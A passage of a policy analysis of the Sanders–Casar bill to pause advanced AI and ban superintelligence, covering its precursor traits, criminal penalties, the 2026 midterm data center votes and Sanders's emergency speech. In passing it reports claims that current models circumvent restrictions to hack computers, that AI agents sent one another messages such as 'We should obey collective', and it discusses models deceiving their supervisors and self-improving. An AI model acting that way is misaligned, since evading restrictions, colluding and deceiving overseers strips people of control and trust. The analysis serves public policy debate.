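4. get final approval before releasing the model to the public

A board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific advice. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. These powers would be permanent, whereas an order under the FRONTIER Act would need a new finding of danger every 90 days. The requirement to submit a plan would involve officials before training starts, earlier than the kind of release approval Bannon asked Trump to impose.

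The precursor ban makes it unclear how much development could resume after the pause. The end of the pause would lift the restriction on large training runs, but the wording Reason quotes does not tie the precursor ban to the pause. If that ban stayed in force, a company with a charter could train a larger model only if the model could neither greatly accelerate AI research nor deceive people. Few frontier models, if any, could meet that condition. The pause the sponsors call temporary could last indefinitely for the most capable models, unless officials read the listed traits narrowly or Congress amended them.

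The bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence through international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. The department would work with the State Department on the agreements. The domestic pause would not depend on what other countries do, whereas Bannon would deal with China first.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. That is a good argument for binding rules over voluntary ones, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about foreign competitors. A more plausible reply would be that a country is more persuasive in asking others to stop once it has stopped itself. But China might use the pause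 to catch up.

Other countries have shown some interest in a ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a British bill with the same aim. An agreement with China would matter more, and Representative Ro Khanna called for one with "basic inspections and safety standards" on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill.

### One current model under the bill

According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and that the use of AI in research and development accounted for most of the acceleration. If both estimates are right, AI alone made progress more than 50 percent faster.

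If Anthropic had trained one of the models doing this work with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the model would be too small for SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act to cover. The table shows how S. 5493 would apply to it.

| Provision | Would it cover the model? | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence defined by general ability | Disputable, since it depends on which people and tasks count | If so, a permanent ban |
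| Superintelligence defined by danger | Only if evaluators found that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | If so, a permanent ban |
| Precursor trait: automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Very probably | No development, possession, funding or use, inside or outside the company |
| Pause on advanced AI | Yes, because it exceeds 10²⁵ operations | No further development until the department is ready |

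The precursor ban would have by far the largest immediate effect. Anthropic would have to stop using the model for its own research and withdraw it from customers. Because even possession would be illegal, the company would also have to delete the model or remove the banned ability.

Removing a model's ability to do AI research would be hard. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and people use the same skills to build ordinary software and study diseases. Training the model to refuse such work would not be enough, since the bill bans the "capacity" to do it and someone might get around the refusal. Anthropic might have to return to an older and weaker model. If the ban took effect before the department opened, no officials would be in place to supervise the removal.

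Reason also concludes that the bill would apply to models that companies already sell. It cites Sanders and Casar, who said when they introduced the bill that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits.

Some of the other traits cover even more systems. Almost any chatbot can deceive a person if asked to bluff in a game or write a convincing lie, so the deception clause, read literally, would cover many small systems that nobody considers a step toward superintelligence. The department could limit the clause to systems that deceive the people trying to supervise them, which is the danger the sponsors have in mind, but that limit would be more secure if Congress wrote it into the law.

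The sponsors' defense of the bill is only partly convincing. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". This is convincing for a specialized system that only reads X-rays, but less so for a general-purpose model, because the model that helps a medical researcher may also automate AI research. Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them "make these products even more advanced". That is a reason to stop the next model, but not to take away one that people already use.

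A transition rule would remove much of the difficulty. Congress could let existing models stay on the market for customers who rely on them, but forbid companies to use the models for AI research, the use that most worries people who fear recursive self-improvement.

Reason also objects more generally that the bill bans systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. That objection is weaker for superintelligence than for most products, because lawsuits could not make up for a catastrophe. But the definition of a precursor is more speculative, since the bill would ban a trait because it could lead to a system that could cause a disaster. The evidence linking each trait to superintelligence therefore needs to be good. It is probably best for automated AI research, which directly produces more capable systems, and it is much weaker for deception in general.

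### Prison, dissolution and vague terms

A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors' summary compares this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, commonly called the "corporate death penalty". These penalties would also apply to attempts to get around the law, such as dividing a large training run into smaller ones to stay under the threshold.

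A dissolved company's assets normally go to its creditors. An illegal model would be among the most valuable of those assets, but no buyer could lawfully possess it. The department would have to make sure every copy was destroyed before the company's staff left and its computers went to new owners.

According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover both intentional violations and reckless ones, in which a person knowingly ignores a serious risk. A good argument for including recklessness is that it gives companies a reason to find out whether a new model can hack or design weapons. If prosecutors had to prove intent, an executive could avoid prison by never asking.

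But the standard is severe when combined with such a broad list of traits. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. The sponsors say current models already hack and automate research, so anyone who trained a stronger one would know it might do the same. Prosecutors could argue that nearly every engineer on a frontier project was reckless. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak because a physicist who builds a bomb knows beforehand what it is.

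The ban on possession would also affect safety research. Outside evaluators can't test a model for dangerous traits without access to it, and some tests require a copy. The law would work only if those evaluators could lawfully hold a banned model while testing it.

The magazine's remaining criticism is that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. This matters less than it first seems, because the prohibition depends on the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and a court could apply those words without defining recursive self-improvement.

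The words the bill does use are a bigger problem. People could reasonably disagree about whether a 50 percent gain in speed is great. "Automate" is also unclear, although Reason argues that it needs no such judgment. For years, researchers have used simple programs that try thousands of settings for a training run and keep the best one. These programs automate one step of AI research and pose no danger of escaping human control. The bill would ban such ordinary tools if "automate" covers a single step, but if it covers only the whole process, a company could stay within the law by keeping a person in charge of one small part.

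Congress could replace these words with a measurable test. For example, the law could restrict a model if it completed a certain share of a laboratory's research tasks without help, or if a research team using it progressed several times faster than one without it. Companies could try to game any such test, but they would at least know the limit before training a model.

### A safety bill presented as a fight with oligarchs

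When Sanders's office announced the bill, it said the purpose was to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The phrase joins two complaints, one about who builds AI and one about whether anyone can control it. The bill deals only with the second. It applies to any person or entity, so it would bind a university or a nonprofit as well as Meta. It would also bind a company half owned by the public, an arrangement Sanders proposed in June.

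The evidence in the announcement was also mostly about control. The announcement quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another in July, such as "We should obey collective", and repeated the companies' promises to pause. The attack on oligarchs mainly explained why the public should not trust these companies to stop on their own.

Casar raised a wider range of complaints when he spoke to voters. On September 6, three days after the announcement, he told the progressive media company MeidasTouch that "everyday folks right now, they're pissed". Common Dreams' *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026) reported that he said OpenAI's Sam Altman was not there to help them and that the industry was trying to eliminate "a huge number of people's jobs".

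The sponsors' summary of the bill contains no duty concerning jobs, children or electricity. Casar had addressed layoffs in a separate bill a month earlier. His office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which he introduced on August 7 with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. It would tax large AI companies and use the money for a Work Protection Administration that creates jobs to offset layoffs. The tax would also help cancel out the tax break companies get when they replace a worker with a machine.

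Three days later he combined the causes again in a letter to Speaker Mike Johnson. He and 17 or 18 other members of Congress asked for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies.

*Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, quotes the letter, which warned first that advanced models threaten Americans' safety and then that AI could displace millions of workers.

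He made the same connection in party politics. In August he urged Democrats to refuse campaign money from the AI industry and criticized Leading the Future, the super PAC that also opposes Bannon's allies. Common Dreams quoted him as saying that the party must be "100% on the side of workers who are vulnerable", and he said it must also side fully with children and people exposed to mass surveillance. Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* presents him and Bannon as the faces of the populist left and right on AI.

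Casar therefore campaigns on these causes together but puts them in separate bills. This gives the ban some protection because S. 5493, unlike Sanders's data center bill, contains no known demands on labor or electricity. Negotiators could not satisfy its supporters by granting those more popular demands and dropping the ban. Congress could still pass the jobs bill and let S. 5493 die, though, and that might satisfy some of the voters Casar won over by talking about layoffs.

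The campaign could also disappoint workers who support the ban to save their jobs, because their employers might keep automating with the models that remain legal. The two bills fit together fairly well, though. If the pause reduced AI companies' income, the tax would raise less money for new jobs, but a slower industry would probably also cause fewer layoffs. Sanders's public fund conflicts more with the ban, because its payments to the public would grow only if the AI companies did.

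### Support inside the companies and in Congress

Some employees of the companies the bill would restrict have endorsed it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, names two. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and he does not want companies to take that gamble. Swante Scholz, who writes software for Google DeepMind but was not speaking for the company, thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe. He called a ban on developing superintelligence "a positive change for the foreseeable future".

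These endorsements make it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of politicians who don't understand the technology. But both men's statements are about the danger of superintelligence, and don't show that frontier researchers support the 10²⁵ threshold or a ban that could cover models they now work on. The roughly 1,200 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July asked for much less.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' concern, did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that he wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable and verifiable agreement between Trump and Xi. The sponsors will have trouble persuading less worried senators if a group like his hesitates.

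The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on milder rules. Even if both chambers passed it, Trump could veto it. The day before the bill's introduction, he told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would keep its lead over China. He also repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

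Voluntary guidelines were easier for members of both parties to agree on than a ban. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams pointed out that companies could ignore the guidelines because they are voluntary.

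The sponsors were also thinking beyond the current Congress. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that progressives consider the ban a top priority for Congress and for potential Democratic presidential candidates. Sanders said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". Even if the bill does not pass, it gives voters and activists a specific text to put to candidates, who must then accept it, reject it or offer something else.

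### A "skinny" bill on self-improvement

In early November Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on November 11, he proposed a "skinny bill" on that subject alone and called it "a really important priority" for the new Congress. According to Reason, he thought it might win some Republican support.

He could be right. A skinny bill could leave out the new cabinet department, which conservatives are likely to oppose as an expansion of government, and the general pause on advanced AI, which Speaker Johnson has said would lose the race with China. On the right, Bannon and Glenn Beck have already accepted the idea behind such a bill by signing the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which rules out systems designed to improve themselves autonomously. The industry's own warnings would also help, since Amodei has cited recursive self-improvement as a main reason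 to slow down.

The proposal would also keep much of what matters most in S. 5493. A rule against AI self-improvement would restrict development inside companies, which most other federal proposals do only weakly. Casar would keep the rule until people had "better control on the situation", so it would be temporary, unlike the ban on superintelligence.

He has not settled how it would work. When the interviewer asked, he pointed to S. 5493, but Reason criticizes that bill's wording on this subject. The larger bill can perhaps be somewhat vague, because a department would write detailed rules. A skinny bill without a department would need a much better definition and an existing agency to enforce it. Self-improvement happens on a company's own computers, out of public view, so inspectors would have to see how the company uses its models every day. Someone would also have to decide when control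 had become good enough to lift the rule.

The companies would probably resist a complete ban, since they now depend on AI for much of their research. Amodei has instead proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Casar and the companies might compromise along those lines with a law that lets AI assist with research but caps how much of it AI may do without people. Such a cap would be easier to pass than S. 5493 and would still be a frontier limit, if the government, not the companies, set it. Either way, Casar would have to start again in January, because S. 5493 expires with the current Congress.

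## The 2026 midterm elections and the plans for 2027

Casar will start again in 2027 in a friendlier Congress. Democrats won both chambers, which Republicans still control, in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. On the same day, dozens of towns voted on data centers, and nearly all opposed building them. Sanders has since cited these local results as a reason for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The local votes are much better evidence of anger about data centers and electricity bills than of support for limiting frontier AI.

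### What the local votes decided

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a count for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, found that voters favored limits in 40 of the 41 local measures on November 3 and in all six earlier in the year. In 13 of the 40, they did so by defeating a measure that would have helped or endorsed data centers. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, gave the same total, 46 of 47, but wrongly described all 46 as restrictions that voters had helped pass.

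Sanders said that 46 of 47 communities had voted for a moratorium or some other limit, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency*. But the 47 were measures, and some places voted on several, including Wilmington, Ohio, which voted on four.

| What voters did on November 3 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban on data centers | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large data centers only | 12 |
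| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Rejected rezoning, a new land use or a project's terms | 6 |
| Opposed data centers in a non-binding vote | 9 |
| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

The measures varied widely in strength, and the nine non-binding votes changed no laws. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or use more than half a million gallons of water a day. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters must approve development of one proposed data center site if it would cost more than $450 million. Perry, Ohio, will still allow very large data centers and give them tax incentives, but developers must first offer the community financial guarantees.

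These towns were not representative of the country. Residents' petitions had put 31 of the 38 measures counted by September on the ballot, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a lobbying firm's tracker (Montminy, 2026), so opponents had already organized in most of these places. Ohio voters approved 11 of the 17 full and partial bans. No state held a statewide vote. Campaigners in Ohio had proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts, but they failed to collect the 413,487 signatures needed by July 1. They now hope to put it to voters in November 2027.

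The voters' reasons were mostly local. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI development. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes utility costs and pollution, and connects the votes to Black environmental organizers' years-long fight. A voter with these concerns may be satisfied if the company builds its data center in another county, even though it could train the same model there.

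Even the bans may allow large training runs, because many of the measures apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts. If each advanced chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, a site just below that limit could run about 12,000 of them. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, they would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in a little over three months.

The votes could still affect frontier AI indirectly. If enough towns refuse data centers, companies will pay more for sites or wait longer for them, and politicians seeking reelection will notice. Hawley called for a national data center moratorium after his party's losses.

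### Candidates and campaign money

Anger over data centers helped Democrats in key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). It is hard to say how much it helped, because Democrats gained almost everywhere. Two days after the election, they were up a net 262 seats in state legislatures, and Republicans had not increased their numbers in any chamber.

The same problem arises with Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate seat. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that El-Sayed has backed proposals similar to Sanders's plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. His victory shows that a candidate can hold that position and win a competitive state in a good year for Democrats, but not that the position won him votes.

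The closest thing to a test of frontier safety as a campaign issue was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, ran and lost. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates, fought over his candidacy. Leading the Future favors light regulation, while Public First favors stricter rules and received $20 million from Anthropic.

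According to The Intercept's analysis, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher in June. Bores said the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". It may have, but other legislators probably also learned that writing a frontier AI law can bring millions of dollars in attacks.

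One advertisement from Leading the Future's side attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts for immigration enforcement, rather than for his AI safety bill. If the industry had expected voters to dislike the bill, it would have had good reason to bring it up. The choice of a different subject suggests that the bill was not a weakness with Democratic voters, even though Bores lost.

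Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on those races and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5 percent of all direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change to a backlash from both parties. The network also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

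Despite this caution, the AI committees lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Public First is a rival of the committees, and many of those Republicans might have lost that year even without AI companies' support.

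A larger figure that appeared after the election is less useful for judging AI money because it combines the committees of the AI and cryptocurrency industries. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races settled. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. AI committees put little into contested races, so much of that money probably came from the cryptocurrency industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) adds that the committees won every race they were always going to win, so a high overall success rate would be weak evidence of their influence.

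Members of Congress have less reason to fear the industry's money in November than they did a year ago. They still have reason to fear it in primaries, where fewer people vote and a few million dollars can have more effect. Progressives such as Casar want Democrats to compete over superintelligence in those same contests.

### Concern, priority and support for a ban

Opposition to data centers extends well beyond the towns that voted. Giella cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, and nearly half of all Americans were strongly opposed. She also cites a Politico poll in which about two out of three respondents saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

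The two percentages are close, but the questions measured different things. Gallup asked whether people would accept a particular kind of building near them, while Politico asked them to judge a danger. Someone who considers the risk moderate may want a ban, more testing or no new law at all. "At least moderate" also combines people who are mildly uneasy with people who expect a catastrophe.

Sanders cites a third figure, that 81 percent of Americans think Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI. This doesn't show what they want Congress to do. A parent who wants age checks on chatbots and a researcher who wants to stop the training of frontier models could both be in that group.

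In the Future of Life Institute's March poll, 69 percent of likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. But the Sanders–Casar ban would not end when researchers proved that superintelligence was safe. People who support waiting for proof may also feel differently about a law that takes away a model they already use at work.

The campaign against superintelligence is weakest in how high voters rank the issue. Existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in the Seismic Foundation's research, although the Hugging Face attack and the warnings that followed may have moved it up. Even so, a voter can tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity and still choose a candidate because of electricity prices. A senator who gives up a limit on frontier AI in exchange for lower electricity bills may lose few votes, even in a state where most people would support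 the limit.

Some critics on the left fear the opposite, that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms they already suffer. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present effects on society or its benefits.

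The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried participants much more than extinction did throughout. This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, because the sample was large and the researchers published their plans before collecting the data.

The survey is weaker evidence about politics. Participants can worry about a second danger without giving anything up, but a Senate committee has a limited number of hearing days, and negotiators usually have to concede something. Ted Cruz canceled a session on AI legislation to concentrate on child safety, which didn't require any change in public concern. Reading a few headlines is also different from hearing a trusted politician repeat the same message for months.

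The experiments therefore don't show what happens when politicians who have promised both causes have to choose between them. Researchers could test this more directly by describing a law that protects children but drops the frontier limit, and asking voters whether they would want their senator to reject it. If most said no, the grievances could attract supporters to the campaign against superintelligence but do little to protect the limit during negotiations.

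### Sanders's emergency speech

On Wednesday, December 2, Sanders told the Senate that AI is a national emergency. His statement had no legal effect because, as Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, only the president can formally declare one. No vote followed the speech. Gioino compares it with Sanders's 2010 speech against a tax deal, which lasted more than eight and a half hours. The 2010 speech made him a national figure, but the deal passed.

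Sanders first warned of a threat to the economy and "the possible loss of many millions of jobs", and raised concerns about privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. He then described recent outages that disrupted banks, air travel, email and a communications system at the National Security Agency. He said they might be the start of "catastrophic breakdowns" in finance, health care, transportation and other services. The Trump administration says the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks, so they are weak evidence about AI unless investigators find that it played a part.

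Sanders gave the most weight to human survival. In February he had spent most of his Senate speech on jobs, but this time he said he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people, and he called the loss of human control the gravest danger. Curi says Sanders is laying out a political strategy centered on survival, for an issue that no presidential candidate in 2028 will be able to avoid.

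Sanders argued that the people who understand AI best, including the pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, say they may not be able to control it. Amodei wrote in January that AI systems are "unpredictable and difficult to control". In Sanders's view, the result could be extinction if these people are right, while the country will have lost some time if they are wrong. He admitted that the fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

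The argument is a strong case for doing something, because even a modest chance of extinction would justify large sacrifices, but it is a less complete case for his own bill. Many of the experts he cited agree with him about the danger but not about the remedy. Amodei wants to pace development and has said that this does not mean halting it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". That supports constraining self-improvement, which a speed limit or Casar's "skinny" bill might do. The argument also assumes that a pause is the safe choice, which people who worry about China dispute.

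Sanders compared AI companies to a toy manufacturer whose product injures children and a restaurant that makes its customers sick. Hawley had used the example of a defective toy car to argue that victims should be able to sue. Sanders went further, concluding that the government should close the business. But officials normally investigate a toy or close a restaurant after someone has been hurt, and Sanders fears a harm that nobody could correct afterward. Drug approval would have been a better comparison, because a drug company has to prove its product is safe before selling it.

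Sanders's use of the election was more doubtful. He called the data center votes "an unmistakable message" and told Congress to stand up to the money of "the Big Tech oligarchs". Grove City residents did send a clear message about large developments there, but they were not asked about superintelligence, and some of them may use the most capable models every day. Sanders needs the comparison because there has been no similar set of votes on superintelligence, the issue he now puts first.

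His request to Congress was narrower than his list of complaints. He asked for legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and he plans to reintroduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in 2027. The complaints help explain why people should distrust the companies, but Congress would not have to settle them before the pause began. This is a big change from his data center bill, which had eight conditions.

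### What a Democratic majority can do

In January Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and votes and which executives Congress calls to testify. The change matters most on the Senate Commerce Committee, where the ban has not advanced since September. Cruz will lose the chair, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to take it. She helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, but the bipartisan federal framework she wanted is far less restrictive than a ban.

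Sanders is set to lead the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. He could use hearings to question AI executives about layoffs, what their chatbots do to children, and even extinction, since a chair has considerable freedom there. But the committee is a natural place to write laws on work and health, and his proposed ban went to the Commerce Committee. The post will therefore make it easier for him to advance grievances about jobs and children's safety than the limit on frontier AI.

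Jim Himes of Connecticut, who is set to lead the House Intelligence Committee, objected when Republicans shut his committee out of closed-door interviews with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and promised to pursue the matter next year. Robert Garcia of California, the likely chair of House Oversight, summed up his plans on election night as "Lawyer up." After four years in the minority, House Democrats will have to divide their time between AI and the many other things they have to investigate, including President Trump.

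The House could pass a version of the ban by a simple majority, and Speaker Mike Johnson will no longer be able to stop it. Democrats would first have to agree among themselves. Elizabeth Warren supports a pause, and progressives want the ban to be a priority. Lori Trahan has focused on the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government temporarily suspend particular models. Amy Klobuchar has been negotiating with Republicans over a bill to block unsafe models. Ro Khanna declined to support even a moratorium on data centers. Many Democrats rely on the construction unions, which want data centers built. When Axios reported on the ban in September, it was unclear how much support the bill would receive, and it was still unclear after the election.

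In the Senate, most bills will still need 60 votes, far more than Democrats have. Sanders would have to win over many Republicans, and the ones most interested in AI have so far asked for less than he has. Hawley wants tests, lawsuits and a halt to data centers. Bannon might persuade some Republican voters, but he would rather have an order from Trump than a law from a Democratic Congress.

The 60-vote rule does not apply to budget bills, and this exception favors the grievance issues. Casar's tax on AI companies would probably qualify for a budget bill, and the stock tax in Sanders's public fund might too. A prohibition on superintelligence almost certainly would not, because it is not about spending or revenue. Democrats could therefore, without any Republican votes, send Trump a bill that taxes AI companies and pays for jobs, but a ban would still need 60 votes, which it may never get.

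Trump could veto either measure, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. He would very likely veto the ban, because he has called the fear of extinction a hoax and opposes international control of AI. If Congress failed to override him, the ban would probably have to wait until his term ends in January 2029. That is a long delay, given that developers of the systems it would cover say progress sped up sharply in the summer of 2026.

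A more modest limit on frontier AI might reach the president sooner as part of a bill he needs, such as the annual defense bill. Republicans tried the same method in 2025 to override state AI laws. A power to suspend a dangerous model would be easier to attach than a ban, since members of both parties have already sponsored legislation to create such a power. In exchange, supporters could have to accept federal preemption of state AI laws, which the industry and many Republicans still want.

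States may act before Congress does. Bonatesta reports that Democrats will control at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers, their first majority since before the 2010 elections. In New York they gained a supermajority in the state senate, which makes it easier to override a governor's veto. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after insisting that its ban on releasing dangerous models be removed. Legislators who want to restore that ban will be better placed to try, unless Congress preempts such a law first.
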